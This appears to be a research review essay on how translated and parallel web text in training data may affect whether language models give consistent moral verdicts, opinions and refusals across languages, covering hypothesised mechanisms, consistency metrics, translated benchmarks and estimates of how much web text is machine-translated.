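# Machine-translated and parallel web text and the consistency of language models' values across languages

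## Translated text in training data and what consistent values would mean

A large language model learns to write by predicting text, mostly from the web, in dozens of languages. In many of those languages, a good part of the web text is translated, much of it by machine, and some of it enters the training data together with the text it translates. People who use one model in several languages sometimes get different refusals, political opinions and moral judgments from it. The question is whether translated text makes the model's answers more alike across languages, makes them less alike, or has no effect.

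*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) tested language models on dilemmas in English and in Chinese, and the verdict on one story from the web forum Reddit differed between the two. In the story, a woman has taken in her sister and brother-in-law, who lost their apartment to medical debts for their child. Her husband is bothered when he sees the couple walk out of the bathroom together, most likely after a shower. At his request, she asks her sister to shower separately from then on, and they quarrel. In English, the verdict was that she was in the wrong, because she and her husband had "imposed an unnecessary restriction on guests experiencing extreme stress over their child's health". In Chinese, it was that she had done nothing wrong, because homeowners may set basic rules and "shared bathing can cause awkwardness in Chinese family culture".

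Li and colleagues picked this case because the verdict flipped, so it illustrates a reversal but can't be used to estimate how common reversals are. They do not name the model that gave the two answers, and they ran each prompt only once. They also told the model that it was a native speaker who thinks exclusively in the language of the prompt, which may have encouraged it to play a role.

### The training and the text

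Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training. The model is trained to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Developers don't specify what it should approve of at this stage, but it learns whatever patterns help with prediction, including which judgments tend to follow which descriptions. In post-training, developers use example conversations and ratings of the model's replies to shape how it answers, including training it to refuse harmful requests. Web text affects the model mainly through pretraining, though developers often translate their post-training examples as well.

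Native text is text originally written in the language in which it appears. Parallel text is text paired with its translation, either by sentence or by whole document. For example, *The landlord must give thirty days' notice* might be paired with the Spanish *El propietario debe avisar con treinta días de antelación*. If the same sentence also exists on the web in Polish and Thai, the four versions are multi-way parallel.

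Programs that harvest such pairs from the web match pages first and then sentences. They sometimes produce misaligned pairs, in which two passages are stored as translations of each other but differ in meaning. For example, *Never leave a child alone in the car* might be paired with *Los niños menores de cinco años viajan gratis* ("Children under five travel free"). *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation* (2018) traces such pairs to errors in matching documents or sentences, and to programs that force a match between passages that were never parallel. For values, a nearly correct pair may do more harm. If *You may refuse the treatment* is paired with a Spanish sentence meaning *You may not refuse the treatment*, the two look like a good match but state opposite norms.

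Translationese is the set of features that distinguish translated text from native text. Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, lists simpler wording, a more conventional style, spelling out what the original left implicit, and interference, meaning traces of the source language. For example, a native English speaker might write *She's thirty and still lives with her parents*, while a clumsy translation from Spanish might read *She has thirty years and continues living in the house of her parents*. Current systems seldom translate that badly, but Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, notes that good machine output still differs detectably from native text and that simple classifiers can identify a translation's source language. Translationese concerns only form, so even a flawless translation can carry foreign assumptions.

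### Values, and three ways to judge them

A model's "values" here are the requests it refuses, the opinions it states when asked, and the verdicts it gives on moral dilemmas. This definition covers only behaviour and leaves open whether anything inside the model should be called values. It also excludes skill and knowledge, so a model that improves its Greek grammar or recalls more facts in Greek has not changed its values. Most experiments that vary the translated text in pretraining have measured skill or knowledge, so any conclusion drawn from them about refusals or moral verdicts is an inference.

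Cross-lingual consistency is the degree to which a model gives equivalent answers to equivalent prompts in different languages, whether or not those answers are right. It is easy to confuse with correctness. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, imagine a model that scores 60% in each of two languages but fails on entirely different questions. Out of a hundred questions, it gets forty wrong in one language and a different forty wrong in the other, so its answers agree on only twenty. If local people are commonly mistaken about those twenty, the model's right answers will not match local opinion either. A model can also be perfectly consistent by inventing the same falsehood in both languages, even if nobody in either place believes it.

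Whether a model's answers match local opinion is a separate question from whether they are correct or consistent across languages. *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026), a paper against training AI on aggregated human preferences, cites UNICEF's estimate that roughly 30% of adults worldwide, and majorities in some countries, believe a child needs physical punishment to be raised properly. The World Health Organization recognizes that such punishment harms children's development and mental health. A model that echoed the majority in each language would match local opinion everywhere, but it would contradict itself across languages and mislead parents in some of them. If it reported the evidence in every language, it would be correct and consistent but disagree with those majorities.

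Moral benchmarks blur the line between correctness and fit with a group's judgments, because people supply the answer key. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of key. Some of its test sets translate dilemmas from English or Chinese sources into other languages but keep the original judgments as the key. Another uses majority judgments collected separately from native speakers of each of six languages. A Hindi score on the translated sets measures agreement with people who judged the dilemmas in English or Chinese, even though it looks like accuracy.

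A model may give consistent answers across languages without holding a steady view. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), which compares model answers with survey data from different countries, reports the highest cross-language consistency for a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that was among the weakest at matching local answers. Its answers were consistent because it was ignoring the language cue.

### Which answers ought to agree

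*Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) gives two easy cases. A model should give the same answer in every language when asked what percentage of the body is water, but if it tells everyone that the emergency number is 911, most of them get the wrong number. An answer is localized when it rightly differs because facts or norms differ by place. Language is only a rough guide to place, however. A Spanish speaker needs 112 in Madrid and 911 in Texas, and Arabic is spoken in well over a dozen countries. Kazeev and Phan give the example of a user who asks whether a contract is enforceable without saying where, and they think the best response is to ask the user for the location.

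A model should refuse requests for help with serious harm in every language. No local custom makes it right to help with a nerve agent in Zulu after refusing in English. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) rules out help with severe harms such as terrorism and mass surveillance in every country. It also says that localization may affect language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts.

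Most moral and political questions fall between the nerve agent and the emergency number, and people disagree about them. Kazeev and Phan want the same minimum standards of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness everywhere. Beyond those, they welcome adaptation where no external benchmark shows one side to be right, for example in advice that weighs family duty against individual choice. They consider the objection that these standards are themselves a Western, post-Enlightenment bundle. They grant that any defence of the standards comes from within a tradition, but reply that each can be judged by something other than a population's preferences, as accuracy is judged against reality and competence by outcomes.

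Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, argue that a sound moral judgment has to take account of the user's local value systems, and they reject the assumption that moral reasoning should have one structure in all languages. Their method lets a model choose different moral grounds for the same situation in English and in Korean. *Positive Alignment* (2026) raises a similar objection to safety rules, which it says assume a consensus about what is harmful when cultures and individuals differ. Amanda Askell of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, is more hopeful. She acknowledges real ethical disagreement but sees "a kind of shared ethics across people and cultures", as quoted in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026).

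Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, propose a compromise that sorts each issue by scope, global or regional, and by whether a recognized norm settles it within that scope. An answer must uphold that norm if one exists; otherwise it should stay neutral, include the missing viewpoints and respect local law and feeling. One problem is that someone must do the sorting. Chen and colleagues' example of a divided issue is LGBT rights, which people may frame as individual rights in the United States and as a breach of traditional morals in many Arab countries. Kazeev and Phan discuss the same issue and deny that any neutral option exists, because a system either accommodates the majority that rejects these rights or overrides it.

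Resck and colleagues argue that a change of language alone should not change a model's stance if the user is the same. Their example is a model that knows it is talking to a British person but still names Shakespeare when asked in English and Cervantes when asked in Spanish. Their principle seems the most useful test for the shower dispute. Adaptation is probably legitimate in this case by Kazeev and Phan's criterion, since no external benchmark settles who may shower with whom. But a bilingual host who asked about her own bathroom in both languages would get both verdicts, and she would learn nothing about her own situation from the difference. The Chinese verdict also does not count as localization just because it mentions Chinese culture. That would take evidence of how Chinese readers judge the story, and the human judgments Li and colleagues use for comparison are the votes of Reddit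 users.

### Four ways translated text could act

Translated text could affect consistency through at least four mechanisms. They are hypotheses, and several may operate at once.

Translated text could import norms, because translation changes the language of a text but not its assumptions. If an American advice columnist tells a 22-year-old to move out and set boundaries with his mother, the Hindi translation gives the same advice, and a model trained on enough such columns may learn to make American judgments in Hindi. Lee and colleagues describe this problem in test questions, where direct translation can set a Korean or Hindi dilemma at Thanksgiving or in a Wendy's, an American burger chain. The same problem could occur on a far larger scale in training text. If it does, the model's judgments should agree more across languages, because those in the target language would move towards those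 in the source language, usually English. They should also fit local opinion less well wherever the two societies differ. This effect doesn't require paired text, so it could occur even if the English originals are not in the corpus.

Pairing matters if the effect works through the model's internal representations. When a passage and its translation appear together, the model can use the first to predict the second, and it does this best if it encodes their common meaning in a form that works for both languages. Over many pairs, sentences with the same meaning should come to produce similar internal activations, called shared representations. Han and colleagues describe parallel data in pretraining as anchors for them. Suppose a model learns in post-training to refuse a dangerous request in English, and the refusal depends on such an activation. The Greek version of the request should then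 trigger the refusal too. This hypothesis therefore also predicts more agreement between languages, but the agreement would extend to subjects that the paired text never mentions and would not inherently favour the source culture. Misaligned pairs should weaken the effect. The same effect could also push the model towards giving one emergency number in every language.

Bad translation could also simply leave the model with a poor grasp of the language. Kunz notes that machine translation reduces the richness of vocabulary and word forms, and that it is used most in low-resource languages, which have little native digital text for training. A model trained on such material may fail to recognise an idiomatic request for a weapon, or mistake who wronged whom in a dilemma. Agreement between languages should then fall, most of all in low-resource ones. The errors should also be scattered, without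 consistently favouring any culture's norms, and rewording a prompt in the same language should often change the verdict. Both patterns would help to distinguish confusion from a real difference in norms.

Finally, translated text could crowd out native text. A training run can use only so much text, so a translated page may replace one that a native speaker wrote about life where the language is spoken. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) conjectures that the tie between a language and a culture depends on how much pretraining text about that culture exists in that language. If the tie weakens, agreement across languages may rise because the model relies more on what it learned from English, or fall because the model lacks the idiom and context it needs to understand the question. Where hardly any native text exists, translation has little to displace. An experiment that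 adds translated text to a fixed amount of native text can't test for crowding out, because it displaces no native text. Replacing native text with translated text does displace it, but the result also includes any other effects of translated text.

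## How inconsistency across languages is measured

Researchers have to quantify disagreement between languages to tell these mechanisms apart. They use several measures, and the same answers can score as consistent on one but not on another. Most of these measures come from research on factual knowledge, and some don't work well for moral verdicts.

### Four measures

The simplest is the flip rate, the share of items on which a model's verdict changes when only the language changes. For N dilemmas judged in languages A and B, it is

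$$F = \frac{\text{number of dilemmas with different verdicts in A and B}}{N}$$

Li and colleagues found flip rates between English and Chinese of about 13% to 37%, depending on the model and the set of dilemmas. Comparing averages would have hidden much of this. On the Reddit dilemmas, OpenAI's o4-mini blamed the narrator in 32.2% of cases in English and 34.2% in Chinese, but 17% of its verdicts changed. Roughly 9.5% must have become harsher in Chinese and 7.5% milder, so the changes almost cancelled out. Changes in refusals can cancel out in the same way if a study reports only the share of harmful requests that a model answers in each language.

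The flip rate doesn't show the direction of the changes. It also gives a marginal change of verdict the same weight as a confident reversal, and it doesn't distinguish faults from legitimate localization.

When a model gives scores instead of verdicts, researchers often correlate the scores in the two languages. If x and y are the scores for the same items in each language, the Pearson correlation is

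$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Correlation ignores any constant difference between languages because its formula subtracts each language's average. Suppose a model rates the acceptability of acts from 1 to 10 and scores every act exactly two points higher in Thai than in English. The correlation is 1, even though every act that scored 4 or 5 in English is above the midpoint in Thai.

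Li and colleagues found a similar pattern. They estimated how strongly each of seven moral considerations, such as harm and loyalty, predicted a harsh verdict, and ranked the considerations by weight. The rankings correlated at 0.88 on average across language conditions, even though many verdicts flipped. Li and colleagues conclude that the models' priorities stay the same and only the harshness of their judgments changes. That may be right, but a ranking of seven items is coarse and leaves out the overall harshness that decides many verdicts.

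Two sets of verdicts will also agree partly by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here P_o is the observed share of agreement, which equals 1 − F. P_e is the agreement expected if the verdicts in the two languages were unrelated but each language kept its own proportion of harsh and mild ones. (Scott's pi is nearly the same as kappa, but pools the proportions of both languages.) If a model condemns 40 of 100 narrators in each language and flips on 20, P_e is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, so kappa is 0.58. A model that condemns only 10 of the 100 in each language, and never the same ones, also flips on 20, but its P_e is 0.82 and its kappa is −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

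Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all answers fall into one category. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, had three people label each of 100 Danish test questions as culturally sensitive or not. All three agreed on 84% of the questions, but a version of kappa for several raters was only 0.25, because 277 of the 300 labels were the same. A model that refuses almost every harmful request in both languages could get a similarly low kappa if just a few verdicts flipped between languages. Kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the flip rate and the proportion of each verdict.

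Ranking-based consistency, or RankC, looks beyond the model's top answer. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, introduced it for factual questions with a fixed list of candidate answers, and *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) still uses it. The model's probabilities put the M candidates in order in each language. P@j is the share of the top j candidates that the two orderings have in common, and RankC is a weighted average of these shares, with most of the weight at the top:

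$$\text{RankC} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j \, P@j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{M-j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{M} e^{M-k}}$$

The RankC score for a pair of languages is the average over all questions. With three candidates, the weights are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the first choices always match but the second and third are swapped. In that case, kappa is a perfect 1, while RankC is 0.878.

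RankC needs the model's probabilities, which companies don't always release, and a candidate list translated into every language. It uses only the order of the candidates, so a 51–49 preference counts the same as a 99–1 preference. For a dilemma with two possible verdicts, RankC adds no information beyond the flip rate, F. Two complete lists of the same two verdicts always overlap fully, so even a reversed verdict scores 0.27, and RankC equals 1 − 0.73F. A 20% flip rate therefore gives a RankC of 0.85, which sounds better.

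### Flips within one language

The number of verdicts that change between languages means little without knowing how many change within one language. Suppose a model judges 100 dilemmas in English and in Chinese, and 20 verdicts flip (these numbers are invented). If 14 verdicts also flip when someone rewords the English dilemmas without changing the facts, or runs them again unchanged, then most of the 20 flips would probably have occurred without any change of language. The excess is 6 in 100. If only 2 verdicts flip in the English rerun, the same 20 are strong evidence that language matters.

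The excess measures how far the change of language shifts the model's probability of giving a harsh verdict, and doesn't identify six particular dilemmas. A model usually samples its answers, so for each dilemma it has some probability p of giving the harsh verdict in English and q in Chinese. Two English runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), two Chinese runs with probability 2q(1 − q), and one run in each language with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the two same-language probabilities from the cross-language probability gives (p − q)². If reruns flip 14 verdicts in each language, the excess of 0.06 corresponds to a typical shift of about 24 percentage points.

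Researchers also need a baseline in both languages. If the Chinese reruns flipped 22 verdicts instead of 14, the average baseline would be 18 and the excess only 2. The second baseline matters most for low-resource languages, where a model's answers are likely to be less stable than in English.

A hundred dilemmas are too few to show that a model's answers flip more often across languages than under rewording if 20 flip across languages and 14 flip under rewording. If 8 dilemmas flip in both cases, 12 flip only across languages and 6 only under rewording. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four. With a thousand dilemmas and the same proportions, such a split would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

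Rewording the prompts is a more useful baseline here than rerunning them. Li and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next word, so a rerun would mostly repeat the first answer even if the verdict was fragile. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often changes to the text flipped verdicts on English dilemmas of the same Reddit type. Trivial changes, such as adding that a conversation took place over breakfast, flipped 7–8% of verdicts, and changes of perspective flipped 21–27%. Replacing the forum's usual question, "AITA" ("Am I the asshole?"), with "Am I at fault" flipped 21.3%.

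Li and colleagues' range of 13–37% is above the figure for trivial changes but overlaps with the figure for changes of perspective. The two studies used different models and stories, so their figures can't simply be subtracted from each other. But a Chinese translator has to choose a replacement for "Am I the asshole?", and that choice alone might account for some of the flips.

Taking a majority vote over several runs reduces the noise. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) used the majority of three answers per scenario to compare models' instant verdicts with their verdicts after reasoning. It found flip rates from 1% to 9%. Majority votes can still differ by chance. If a model gives the harsh verdict 80% of the time, two single answers disagree 32% of the time, and two majority votes of three answers each still disagree 19% of the time.

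Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, show how much noise can affect these measurements. They asked six models from Google and OpenAI, in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, to imagine surveying people on topics from the World Values Survey, an international poll. They scored a model's cultural alignment by how well the imagined support for each position correlated with the real support. They also measured self-consistency, the correlation between a model's scores across repeated questions on the same topics. The models were less self-consistent than resampled data from the human survey, which scored 0.66 to 0.84.

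In a regression, self-consistency strongly predicted cultural alignment, with a coefficient of 0.62. Skill in the language was a less reliable predictor. Greater skill was associated with better alignment for Google's Gemma models in all four languages, but with worse alignment for OpenAI's models in Dutch. Some of the models' apparent misunderstanding of Danish or Dutch values may therefore be due to inconsistent answers.

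Rystrøm and colleagues measured fit with survey populations, so applying their result to consistency across languages is an inference. Noise weakens any correlation, which supports the inference. If a model's scores from repeated runs correlate at only 0.5 within each language, its scores in two languages will correlate at only about 0.5, even if its underlying tendencies are identical in both.

Items whose answers should not vary by language provide another baseline. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) collected moral ratings in nine languages for 15 stories whose acceptability might depend on a country's institutions and 9 control stories whose acceptability should not. Ratings varied across languages no more for the first set than for the controls. Without the controls, the variation could have been mistaken for evidence that models absorb each society's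 experience of its institutions.

### How accuracy inflates consistency

Two correct answers to the same question always agree, so consistency on factual tests tends to rise as models improve, even if their mistakes in different languages are unrelated. For example, a model that answers 95% of factual questions correctly in each of two languages must give matching answers to at least 90% of them.

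Mishra and colleagues use a measure that removes this effect on multiple-choice tests. It has the same form as kappa but computes the expected agreement from the accuracies a₁ and a₂ in the two languages, with C answer options:

$$P_e = a_1 a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{C-1}$$

If a model is 95% accurate in both languages on four-option questions, the agreement expected from accuracy alone (P_e) is about 0.90, so agreement on 90% of questions scores roughly zero. On exam questions in 20 languages, Mishra and colleagues found that larger models were more consistent even by this measure, and that consistency was higher in science and mathematics than in other subjects. Qi and colleagues had found that RankC rose by only two percentage points over a fivefold increase in the size of BLOOM, an older open model. Both the models and the measures differ, so it's unclear which explains the contrast.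 Mishra and colleagues' measure also needs an answer key, which a moral dilemma doesn't have.

Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, deal with the problem in another way. They compared models' direct answers to factual questions with answers that the models reached by working through several languages and combining the results. The share of answer pairs that agreed across languages rose from 49.8% to 74.1%, but accuracy rose too. To separate the two, they sorted the pairs by whether both answers were right, only one was, or neither was. They then asked how much agreement the new method would have produced if each kind of pair had agreed as often as it did under direct answering:

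$$\text{expected agreement} = \sum_{s} P_{\text{direct}}(\text{agree} \mid s)\; P_{\text{new}}(s)$$

Here s stands for the three kinds of pair. The result was 68.1%, so about 18 of the 24 points of improvement came from more answers being right, and the other 6.0 came from something else.

Sorting moral verdicts this way requires first deciding which are right. But understanding probably plays a similar role, because a model that understands a story in both languages is more likely to judge it the same way. Researchers could ask the model factual questions about each story, such as who asked whom to shower separately, and report the flip rate for the stories it understood in both languages.

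Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, separate language skill from local knowledge with a subtraction. They compared performance in English and in 13 other languages, both on general questions and on questions about the local culture:

$$\text{knowledge gap} = (\text{local} - \text{English})_{\text{cultural}} - (\text{local} - \text{English})_{\text{general}}$$

On general questions, models did worse in the local language by an average of 0.79 on a log-odds scale, enough to lower a 50% chance of a right answer to about 31%. On cultural questions the raw results were mixed, but after subtracting the gap on general questions, the local language did better in 98% of model-language combinations. The test measured knowledge, but the same design could work for values if a study included items on which nobody expects local norms to differ and subtracted the disagreement on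 those.

### What translation does to a test

Most tests that compare languages translate their questions from English, so translated text is in the test as well as in the training data. A mistranslation can make a model look inconsistent across languages when it isn't. For example, if the Zulu version of a dilemma drops a "not", the model may give a sensible verdict on a different story. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that translation errors mainly shift absolute scores and have less effect on how models rank against each other. These errors are therefore a bigger problem for comparing languages within one model than for choosing between models, because each language's translation has its own errors.

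A translation can also keep the facts but change the tone. For *RealityTest* (2026), a survey about how people probe whether they are talking to an AI, a French-speaking author read the first machine translations and found that they were losing the conversational register. Tone may matter a lot in a moral dilemma, where a narrator can sound contrite or smug.

Local terms cause problems whether the translator keeps, drops or replaces them. Li and colleagues told their translation models to adapt the stories culturally where appropriate. In one story, YouTube became the Chinese app Little Red Book, which seems harmless. In another, the English sentence says that the narrator's sister-in-law lives at home while her mother pays many of her bills, but the corresponding Chinese sentence says she is around sixty and "lies flat", slang for giving up on effort. Li and colleagues present such pairs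 as having the same meaning in different words, but the changed details in the second story could easily affect a moral verdict.

Translation can also hide differences in how a model makes judgments across languages. A dilemma about an American teenager's curfew is still about an American teenager when translated into Hindi, and a model may apply American norms to it in both languages, as a Hindi-speaking reader might. The matching answers are weak evidence of how the model would judge a dilemma that came from an Indian family.

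Filtering can have a similar effect. *MUBENCH* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a test in 61 languages that leaves out questions OpenAI's GPT-4o flagged as culturally sensitive. GPT-4o flagged about 6% of the translated items from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but almost none of the science questions. Because a flag in one language removed a question from all 61, and other filters removed poor translations, TruthfulQA shrank by about 28%. Removing culturally sensitive questions makes sense for a test of skill, but in a study of values it would remove many of the questions on which languages are most likely to differ.

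Thellmann and colleagues tested whether translated questions can stand in for native ones. They compared DeepL machine translations of MMLU, a large English set of multiple-choice exam questions, with tests written in Estonian, Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Lithuanian. They ran 29 models on both tests in each of seven pairings. The two tests ranked the models most similarly when the native test was a set of Swedish entrance and licensing exams. The Kendall correlation there was 0.89, which means the tests put about 19 in 20 pairs of models in the same order. The rankings were least similar for SwedishFacts, a test of facts about Sweden, with a correlation of 0.51, or about three pairs in four.

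Strong models do well on most tests, so Thellmann and colleagues then checked whether the translated score still helped to predict the native score once they had accounted for model size and reading skill in the language. They found robust evidence that it did in four pairings and marginal evidence in two. They found no significant benefit for SwedishFacts, which was also the only test without multiple-choice options, so either its local content or its format could explain the result. A Norwegian quiz full of local content was among the four robust cases, so local content alone didn't make translated tests useless.

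All of this evidence concerns knowledge, and it compares models with one another, not one model's answers across languages. For values, translated dilemmas probably work best where both societies share the moral problem and worst where it depends on local institutions or customs. This is an inference, but a study that used only translated dilemmas could not detect this weakness.

### What the checks can rule out

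Back-translation is the easiest check. It translates the foreign version back into English, without access to the original, and compares the two English texts. It can rule out large losses of meaning, such as a missing clause, but the comparison is often crude. *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026) accepted Chinese items if the returned English shared enough words and phrases with the original, a score that a dropped "not" would barely lower. In one sample, 213 of 228 items passed. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), the back-translated Zulu scenarios kept noticeably less of the original wording than those in other languages, although they still scored fairly high on an automatic measure of meaning.

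Back-translation can also hide errors in the first translation, either by correcting them or by making the same mistakes in reverse. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation Across High- and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) warns that a system translating in both directions may have the same biases each way, and tested for this by using other models for the back-translation.

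Back-translation can also serve as a same-language baseline. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) trained an English model on text translated into Spanish and back, to separate the effect of wording from the effect of language. A study of dilemmas could back-translate its questions for the same purpose. If the back-translated English versions change as many verdicts as the Chinese versions do, translated wording may fully explain the changes.

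Bilingual readers can catch problems that automatic scores miss, such as a wrong tone or a loaded term. In *MUBENCH*, GPT-4o gave its own Japanese translations 4.01 out of 5 for natural, uncontaminated wording, while human raters gave them 3.62. In most of the other languages GPT-4o was stricter than the humans, so its scores aren't consistently too high or too low. Bilingual checking is slow, and studies often limit it to a sample. It also can't make a foreign situation local, so the Hindi curfew story can pass as accurate and fluent even though it is still about an American family.

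Repeating a test with a second translator can rule out the first translator's quirks as the cause of a difference between languages. Li and colleagues' models were on average 5.6 percentage points less likely to blame the narrator in Chinese than in English. With Google Translate in place of the original translation model, the difference was in the same direction but only 2.6 points. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect doesn't depend on one translator. But the 95% interval for the change between translators ran from about zero to 7.4 points, so the first translator may have caused none of the original difference or all of it. A second translator also can't reveal flaws that both share, such as a setting that neither was free to change.

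Only natively written items remove translation from the local-language side entirely. But a dilemma written in Chinese has no English counterpart, so a flip rate cannot be calculated for it. Zhang and colleagues therefore started with native questions and translated them into English, keeping only the translations that native speakers rated highly. Any problems introduced by translation are then in the English versions, and English is usually the language in which models are strongest.

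The best design probably uses items originally written in each language and translates each set into the other. If a model is more lenient in Chinese whether the Chinese or the English text is the translation, translation alone is a poor explanation. Li and colleagues' data come close to this. Of their 13 models, 9 were more lenient in Chinese on the Reddit dilemmas and 12 on the dilemmas of Chinese origin. However, Li and colleagues had rewritten the Chinese dilemmas from multiple-choice questions into first-person stories in the style of the Reddit forum, so they were not quite native text.

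## How much web text is translated, and how well it is paired

Much of the translated text in training data is there because such text is common on the web, whereas researchers add translated text to their tests deliberately. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) estimated how much translated text the web contains by looking for sentences that exist in several languages.

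### Counting translations

They started from ccMatrix, a set of 10.9 billion sentence pairs from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. According to *CCMatrix* (2019), its builders used LASER, a program that turns a sentence in any language it supports into a list of numbers called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings should get similar embeddings, so the French sentences whose embeddings are closest to that of an English sentence are candidate translations.

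Thompson and colleagues merged these pairs into groups, working from the best match to the worst. If both sentences of a pair were new, the pair started a group. If one was already in a group, the other joined it. The pairs *hello–hola* and *hello–olá*, for example, become one group in English, Spanish and Portuguese. After removing duplicates, they had 6.4 billion sentences in 2.2 billion groups, covering 90 languages.

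Of the sentences that had a translation, 57.1% were multi-way parallel, meaning they belonged to groups of three or more languages. Thompson and colleagues could calculate shares of all crawled text only for the 54 largest languages. In English, 9.4% of unique sentences had a translation, and in French 17.5%. Both figures include originals, because the method doesn't show which version came first. Sentences in smaller languages tended to belong to larger groups, with an average of 8.6 languages for the ten smallest languages and 4.0 for the ten largest.

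To judge how the translations were made, Thompson and colleagues used CometQE, a model trained on human ratings to score a translation against its source. They scored a million pairs in each of eight translation directions among English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese. Professional linguists also sorted 10,000 of the English sentences by topic.

| Languages in the group | Share of sentences | Average quality score | English sentences on "conversation and opinion" |
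|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.9% | 74.5 | 22.5% |
| 3–4 | 29.7% | 72.7 | 29.9% |
| 5–7 | 15.7% | 70.4 | 33.3% |
| 8 or more | 11.7% | 68.3 | 40.1% |

Translation quality fell as group size increased in all eight language directions, and the pattern held for sentences of similar length. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machines produced most of the translations in the large groups, which is plausible because few publishers would pay people for eight poor translations. Wrongly matched sentences would also get low quality scores, but LASER should give them lower match scores because their embeddings are less similar, and match scores were higher in the larger groups. Machine translation explains both the low quality and the high match scores, because LASER scores machine translations about 2.8 percentage points higher than human ones on average. The sentences in large groups were also shorter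 and more predictable, so they should have been easier to translate well.

There is less evidence for low-resource languages, where the conclusion matters most. Thompson and colleagues infer that machine translation makes up a large fraction of all web text in those languages. But none of their quality scores involves a low-resource language, and they had no total to compare with for the 36 smallest languages. The developers of ParaCrawl, another collection of paired web text, gave them some informal support. They said that simple rules to filter out common translation plug-ins removed most of the pairs they had scraped in low-resource languages that popular translation systems cover.

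### What gets translated in bulk

"Conversation and opinion" was a broad category, and the linguists' instructions put a line of fiction about a warrior in it. Thompson and colleagues therefore searched the web for 100 of the category's sentences from the large groups. The vast majority came from low-quality articles on subjects such as being taken more seriously at work, tips for new boat owners and deciding to be happy. The English showed no signs of being a translation. Thompson and colleagues suspect that publishers produce these articles in English and translate them into many languages to earn advertising money. News and law were less common in large groups than in pairs, while religion was more common.

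Articles like these could import English-language norms about work and happiness. They seem less likely to directly affect a model's answers about elections or its refusals to help with weapons. Both points are inferences from the articles' topics, since Thompson and colleagues trained no models.

### Blind spots and later estimates

The method misses a translation if its original was not in the crawl or if LASER failed to match the two, which happens more often in low-resource languages. It also counts wrong matches as translations. Common Crawl may contain a larger share of translations than the web as a whole, because it finds new pages by following links and many pages link to their own versions in other languages.

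The figures are also old, because the crawls ran from December 2017 to February 2020, before chatbots made fluent text easy to produce in many languages. In 2026, Kunz still relies on Thompson and colleagues for the share of translated text and expects that share to rise quickly.

Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling*, collected South Slavic web text in 2021–22 and again in 2024. Each time, they inspected the websites that supplied the most text and removed those consisting mostly of machine translation, other automatically generated text or garbled characters. This removed 1% of texts the first time and 15% the second. The figures don't separate machine translation from text that a chatbot wrote directly in Croatian or Serbian. They also may not cover the same languages, because the first inspection was limited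 to Slovenian and Croatian.

A new global estimate would be hard to make from signs of machine translation in the text itself. Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, asked three language models from 2025 to tell machine translations from human ones. In English, the models caught only 14–30% of the machine translations. On legislative text, Claude Opus 4 labelled 23% of the machine translations as machine-made, but also 26% of the human ones, so its labels were no better than guesses. Classifiers trained for the task did well on output from translation systems they had seen in training but missed more of the output from unfamiliar ones. Longer passages were easier to classify. Telling translated text from native text is a different task and may be easier, but a survey of the web would still include text from many unfamiliar systems.

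### How mining produces bad pairs

Programs that mine the web for translations usually don't accept a pair just because its embeddings are close, since some sentences are close to almost everything. They use a margin score, which compares the similarity of two sentences with that of their other near matches. *Low-Resource Corpus Filtering using Multilingual Sentence Embeddings* (2019) gives it as

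$$\text{margin}(x,y) = \frac{2k\cos(x,y)}{\sum_{y' \in NN_k(x)} \cos(x,y') + \sum_{x' \in NN_k(y)} \cos(x',y)}$$

Here cos is the similarity of two embeddings, and NN_k(x) is the k sentences in the other language that are closest to x. The score is above 1 when x and y are closer to each other than they are, on average, to their k nearest sentences. A mining program keeps pairs that score above some threshold, as *WikiMatrix* (2019) describes for a collection mined from Wikipedia.

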